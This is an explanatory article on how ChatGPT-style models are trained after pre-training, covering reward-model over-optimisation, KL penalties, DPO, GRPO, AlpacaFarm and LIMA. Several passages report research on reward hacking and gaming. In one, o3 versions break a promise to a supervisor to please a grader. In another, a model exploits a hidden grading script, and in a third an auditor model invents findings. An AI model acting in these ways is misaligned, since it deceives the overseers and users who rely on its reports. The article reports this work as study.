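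The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given reward model. (The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.) The divergence grows throughout training, so increasing $d$ amounts to training for longer. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

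With larger reward models, $b$ shrank steadily while $a$ hardly changed, so the peak came later and was higher. The table illustrates this with $a = 1$ and invented values of $b$. The last column is for training in two rounds, with a new reward model in between.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, $b = 0.5$ | Gold score, $b = 0.4$ | Gold score, $b = 0.5$, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
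| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 2.61 |
| 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 | 2.45 |

In the second column, the policy ends up worse than the supervised model it started from, which has a gold score of zero.

More comparison data also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped considerably, but training on the same data four times didn't. InstructGPT had far more than 2,000 comparisons, but its trainers disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of cases, whereas the gold model was perfectly consistent.

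The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. This is reassuring for anyone training a large chatbot against a small reward model, though the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty to InstructGPT's training to reduce over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings, and they switched the penalty off for their other experiments.

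### What new rankings can and cannot fix

Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to two main causes. One is noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed. When training selects for high scores, the share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

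If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement in score is real. The noise makes the answers improve more slowly than the score, but it can never make them worse, so it can't explain the fall after the peak. The researchers think the fall happens mainly because the policy's answers have moved outside the range the reward model learned from, as with the 600-word answers about bread. They associate the noise with $a$ and the unfamiliar answers with $b$.

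Repeating the cycle helps only with the second cause. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ with the same constants, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

so repetition adds $b\,d \log k$, and the part with $a$ stays the same. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds would raise the peak tenfold, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, and didn't test it.

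Their experiment also leaves out a third problem, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. Trainers can prefer an answer for a bad reason. If most of them rank longer answers higher regardless of content, every new round of rankings will repeat that preference, and every new reward model will learn it.

### Repeated phrases

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness and overused phrases partly on over-optimisation, citing the work by Gao and colleagues and the earlier study of summaries by Stiennon and colleagues.

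The KL penalty does little to prevent a stock phrase. Suppose the phrase "a language model trained by OpenAI" appears in 1 out of 100 of the supervised model's answers. If the policy starts including it in every answer, the log-ratio for the phrase is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is about 0.09. So if the phrase adds more than 0.09 to the score of a typical answer, including it in every answer increases the average reward even after the penalty. The reward model scores each answer separately, so repeating the phrase across answers doesn't lower any of their scores.

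According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman said in a podcast that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same story themes and character names. If one kind of story scores slightly higher than the rest, the policy gets the most reward by writing it every time.

A trait can also spread without earning any points itself, if it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the evolution of traits in a population. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait $s$ is after one round of selection is

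$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. The researchers trained a toy policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. Traits that were correlated with the reward became more common, and those with a negative correlation became rarer, as the equation predicts.

Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, $\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta$, is a special case, because for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, $p(1-p)\Delta$ equals the trait's covariance with the score.

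*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives a newer example, with a language model as the judge. The researchers trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. At first the judge scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were harder to exploit. The researchers also had to include targets with no hidden misbehaviour to keep false accusations rare. ChatGPT's reward model also learned from comparisons, but during PPO it scored each answer separately, as the judge did at first.

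### Models that anticipate their grader

Nothing described so far requires a model to represent that it is being scored. A policy may pick up a stock phrase simply because PPO reinforced it. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but expected that later models might be able to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for something close to this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning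 two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other set described the reverse. The researchers then compared how the copies behaved.

In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late version from a single run of reinforcement learning:

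| | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | Broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | Broke the promise 87% of the time | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken its promise at a rate close to that 87%, so in this test the documents revealed the model's dependence on the grader mostly by making the model more honest.

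The researchers ran similar tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, though more in some than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

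Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that helps in many training tasks, unlike a trick that works in only one. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* found that sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it was very rare at the start. Researchers are trying to measure such pressures in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning.

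ChatGPT's training was very different from the o3 run. Its reward came from a model trained to predict trainers' rankings and applied to one chat message at a time. The o3 run aimed to improve capabilities, and the tested versions had no safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released. They also reasoned at length before acting, sometimes explicitly about graders, whereas GPT-3.5 had no separate reasoning stage. There is no evidence that the original ChatGPT represented its reward model in any way, and its flattery and stock phrases can be explained without assuming that it did.

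### Reproducing PPO in the open

Outside researchers cannot repeat ChatGPT's training without the data, but they have closely reproduced a predecessor, OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes this reproduction, which used the open Pythia models in several sizes. It also lists the many small implementation choices that made the reproduction succeed. OpenAI's brief launch post for ChatGPT leaves out details of this kind.

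PPO also takes a lot of compute and memory. Training the largest InstructGPT model required four networks with 362 billion parameters in total: the policy and the frozen supervised model, with 175 billion each, and a reward model and a value function, with 6 billion each. The policy must also generate new answers for every batch. Many of the methods developers use today remove one or more of these parts.

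### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the most. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy $\pi^*$ given earlier. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $c(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

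$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is almost as simple as supervised fine-tuning. This method needs no reward model or value function, and the chatbot generates no answers during training.

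Over-optimisation still happens with DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested them, using GPT-4 to judge how often their answers beat human ones. The win rate followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO. Correcting for length didn't stop the win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse. Comparison data can also become outdated for DPO, because the pairs stay the same while the policy moves away from them.

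### Replacing the value function

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clip limit and the freshly written answers but removes the value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average score of the group serves as the prediction. Each answer's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

In the earlier example, the four answers to the baker scored 1.2, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9. Their mean is 0.225 and their standard deviation is 0.80, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so "three" gets no more credit than "dough". But the developer doesn't need a value network, which can be as large as the policy and is often hard to train. If all the answers in a group score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

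### Answers that a program can check

For tasks such as maths and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a checker. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as one of three main ways to train a base model further, alongside supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences. A correct checker stays accurate when the policy's answers change, so developers can train against it for much longer than against a reward model.

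The researcher Beren Millidge, on the same podcast as Schulman, suggested another reason this works well. Imitation requires the model to match every token of someone else's reasoning, most of which doesn't matter, while a verdict of right or wrong contains only the part that matters. Having to match irrelevant tokens also made the sentence about "chilly" dough hard to learn from.

A checker is reliable only if it tests for the right things, though. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of o3 that found a hidden grading script and added unrelated code because the script checked for it.

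Developers still repeat the cycle as OpenAI did, though not always with PPO. Lambert describes current practice as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or a language model scores them, and the developer trains on the results with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best answers. PPO is still used, often in modified form. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) says he thinks better algorithms than PPO probably exist, but researchers have no agreed way to tell from benchmark results which algorithm will work on a new problem.

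## How much each part contributed

OpenAI hasn't published any test of a version of ChatGPT trained with one part of the method left out. To find out what the model-written suggestions contributed, for example, it would have had to train a second chatbot on conversations that trainers wrote without them, then have people compare the two. Schulman told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT had seemed a bit more factual and safe than other models in the team's "limited evaluations" before the launch. But those evaluations compared whole models, so they couldn't show which part of the training was responsible.

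The best substitutes are OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, the recollections of people who built ChatGPT, and experiments that outside researchers ran on open models.

### InstructGPT, stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues compared their models at each stage of training. On customers' prompts, trainers liked GPT-3's answers least. Giving GPT-3 a good opening text with examples helped, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and PPO produced the best answers. Trainers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with such an opening text 71% of the time (±4 points). They preferred InstructGPT to the largest supervised model 73.4% of the time.

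These percentages aren't consistent enough to show the value of each stage by subtraction. InstructGPT won about as often against the supervised model as against GPT-3 with an opening text, even though trainers generally ranked the supervised model higher than GPT-3 with that text. A safer conclusion is that every stage helped and that PPO added a lot to what the demonstrations had achieved.

The customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

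Trainers also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On these prompts, fine-tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. It was also cheap. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second.)

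The base model probably still mattered. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where an answer that attempts the task easily beats one that goes off topic, regardless of how much knowledge either model has. The small model must have had much less knowledge than the large one, and a test with more factual or technical questions would probably have shown the difference.

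The researchers also tested whether other training data would have worked as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Trainers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Both models also did worse than the supervised model, which had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consist mainly of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. So the examples' similarity to real requests mattered more than their number.

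On other measures, the stages rank differently. Mixing in pre-training text repaired only part of PPO's damage to benchmark scores. With it, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. In a toxicity test, the supervised model was the least toxic, but trainers liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or broken.

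These results are weak evidence about dialogue. Chat accounted for only 8.4% of customers' prompts, and a judge saw one prompt with one answer from each model, so most comparisons did not test whether a model could keep track of a user's earlier messages. The researchers also did not compare models trained with and without two-role conversations, which OpenAI added for ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT's makers credited

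In an early 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike, a member of the team, called ChatGPT "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and said the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. Schulman agreed that scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use because it was better at inferring what people meant, and because users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

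Liam Fedus recalled that the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT, added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". By InstructGPT he probably meant the version in the API. His account is compatible with what Leike and Schulman said if the conversational data mainly changed how the model used the abilities it already had.

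Schulman later told Patel that either a chat interface around the earlier instruction-following model or repeated human editing could have come close to ChatGPT. This makes both the conversations and the reinforcement learning sound less essential, but both alternatives still use human feedback. The earlier model had already been through reinforcement learning, and repeated editing shares one advantage of reinforcement learning, which is that the training text stays close to the model's own output.

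The word "close" also doesn't cover factual accuracy, one of the earlier model's weaknesses. Schulman told MIT Technology Review that accuracy had been the team's biggest concern before the release. The conversational data may therefore have improved typical answers only a little but still helped make OpenAI comfortable with releasing the chatbot.

Patel also asked about GPT-4, whose newest version at the time scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original. Elo is a chess rating system that websites apply to chatbots by having visitors vote between two answers. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to training after pre-training, citing better and more data, more rounds of release and data collection, and new kinds of annotation. That work took more than a year and was on a different model, but it shows he thought such training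 could improve a model substantially.

According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman also believes that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. On that view, people mostly lacked the knowledge of what to do. This doesn't show how much the base model and the later steps each contributed, because a small team would have needed to know how to do both.

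All of this is recollection or opinion, and none of the interviews includes measurements. Readers can also easily confuse the model's quality with the product's popularity. Leike admitted that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. It was free and had a simple interface, which had nothing to do with training.

### Separating demonstrations, rankings and PPO

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on the later steps comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They started with LLaMA, an open base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations. They then collected human choices between pairs of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and tried several ways of learning from the same choices. The judges were 16 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. To evaluate a model, workers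 compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

| Model | What happened after pre-training | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Nothing | 6.5% |
| Supervised | Imitated 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| Supervised, more data | Imitated 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Binary FeedME | Supervised, then imitated the answers people preferred | 37.9% |
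| Expert iteration | Supervised, then imitated answers that the reward model scored highest | 45.7% |
| Best of 1,024 | Supervised, with the reward model choosing among 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| PPO | Supervised, then PPO against the reward model | 55.1% |

The first 10,000 demonstrations brought by far the largest improvement, and five times as many brought none. Because all the models faced the same opponent, the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough way to compare the stages. It measures improvement by the change in the log-odds of winning:

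$$\log\frac{0.443}{0.557} - \log\frac{0.065}{0.935} \approx 2.44 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.551}{0.449} - \log\frac{0.443}{0.557} \approx 0.43$$

By this measure, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 85% of the total gain and PPO for 15%. The same measure implies that people would prefer the PPO model to the supervised one about 61% of the time, but InstructGPT beat its supervised model 73% of the time.

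One likely reason for the difference is that text-davinci-003 wrote the demonstrations in AlpacaFarm. OpenAI had already trained that model with PPO, so imitating its answers passed on some of what it had learned from rankings. People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and many were very short, which left more for PPO to improve. ChatGPT's demonstrations were in between, since trainers could use model-written suggestions. If those suggestions came from a model that had learned from rankings, ChatGPT would have gained some of the benefit of rankings in its first training step.

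AlpacaFarm also separates the value of the rankings from the value of PPO. Using the reward model to pick the best of 1,024 answers, without training the chatbot further, raised the win rate by 6.4 points, while PPO raised it by 10.8. The reward model alone could therefore provide more than half of PPO's gain, although generating 1,024 answers to every question would take far too much computation for a public chatbot. Training the model to imitate the answers that people had preferred made it worse.

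PPO can add a lot or nothing, depending on the quality of the rankings. Dubois and colleagues also ran it with rankings from language models instead of people. With consistent judgements from GPT-4, the trained model won 50% of the time. With a mixed group of simulated judges, whose choices the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the time to imitate human inconsistency, it won 43%, no better than the supervised model.

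Longer answers probably account for some of the improvement. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, and PPO increased this to 637 (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, apparently by mistake). The workers tended to prefer longer answers. Length may also explain why the small PPO model appeared to beat ChatGPT, which won only 52.9% of its comparisons. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

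All the instructions were single requests, so AlpacaFarm is no more informative about dialogue than the InstructGPT experiments.

### A thousand examples and thirty conversations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform when trained on demonstrations without rankings. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant, and took the other 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

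Crowdworkers then compared answers from this model, LIMA, with those from other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models, so LIMA might have won because of its pre-training. The result therefore isn't a test of RLHF. The researchers didn't continue training LIMA with rankings, which they would have had to do to measure what rankings add.

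LIMA's thousand answers also add up to about 685,000 tokens, going by the published averages, which is slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in InstructGPT's much larger set of short demonstrations. The wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens each. LIMA needed few examples, but they were long and careful. In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

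LIMA provides the best available evidence about dialogue data. None of its model's 1,000 training examples was a conversation, but the model could still hold a coherent one. LIMA reports that adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved this ability.

If GPT-3.5 was similar, ChatGPT would have needed only a few two-role conversations to learn that messages alternate and that a reply may refer to an earlier message. The rest might have taught it things that are harder to learn from a few examples, such as when to ask a question or admit a mistake. LIMA's responses to harmful requests show the limits of a small dataset. Its training data included 13 examples of partial or full refusals, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It mostly failed when that intent was implicit.

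Later work on open models also suggests that supervised fine-tuning sets much of a model's manner. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested several versions of Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases at each stage of training. It gave them choices between risky options and fitted a standard psychological model to their answers. For the ordinary assistant with 7 billion parameters, the first two fitted numbers were 0.88 and 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.88 and 0.81 after DPO. For the version trained to reason at length, they were already 1.27 and 1.13 after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers found no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning, and think supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the difference between the two versions. But attitudes to risk are only a small part of a model's behaviour.

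### Bringing out abilities or adding them

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. OpenAI made much the same point when it claimed that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do.

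In one comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, someone pasted in a short program and asked what the list C was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from a quiz. InstructGPT gave an explanation, though not a completely correct one. But when the researchers sampled GPT-3 repeatedly, it answered the question about half the time, so it had some of the ability before fine-tuning. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French, although very little of its training data was in languages other than English.

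Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, consider the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples and measured performance on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Performance kept improving as a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling helped by a predictable amount. Improvements in style levelled off after as few as 100 examples, according to the summary of their findings in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). People may mostly be responding to style when they choose between answers, so preference tests like LIMA's can make fine-tuning look finished long before the model stops improving at maths.

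The second paper extends the finding to reinforcement learning. In its experiments with a 1-billion-parameter base model, a small amount of supervised data was enough to teach the structure of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The researchers expect larger models to need even less supervised data, but haven't tested this.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a base model solves a certain maths problem in 10% of its attempts. In 50 attempts, it will find the solution at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. If training raises its success rate to 80%, someone who asks whether the model can ever solve the problem will say that nothing has changed, while a user who sees only one answer will say that the model has learned to solve it.

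*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates how much additional information a model needs to reach a given score on a task. For SmolLM3, a small open model, training after pre-training raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. The researchers considered it more important that this training greatly reduced the information needed to reach strong performance. So the later training made existing abilities much easier to use and also raised the best score the model could reach. But the training data included examples written for both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect.

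The stages of a modern model's training make the division even harder. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter base model scored 23.5 in maths and 19.8 in coding after 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. The developers then trained it on roughly 100 billion more tokens, deliberately including more science and maths, and the scores rose to 59.8 and 31.9. This stage, called midtraining, used less than 2% of the tokens and clearly added ability, but by convention it counts as part of making the base model. If the developers had called it fine-tuning, it would count as strong evidence against the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The amount of text matters more than the name, and 100 billion tokens is over 100,000 times as many as LIMA's examples contained.

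ChatGPT's demonstrations were probably much closer in volume to LIMA's than to a midtraining stage's, and its reinforcement learning rewarded the answers people preferred, with no program to check them. For both reasons, the training likely mostly brought out what GPT-3.5 could already do. Schulman's remark about benchmark scores also suggests this, but OpenAI never published the scores.
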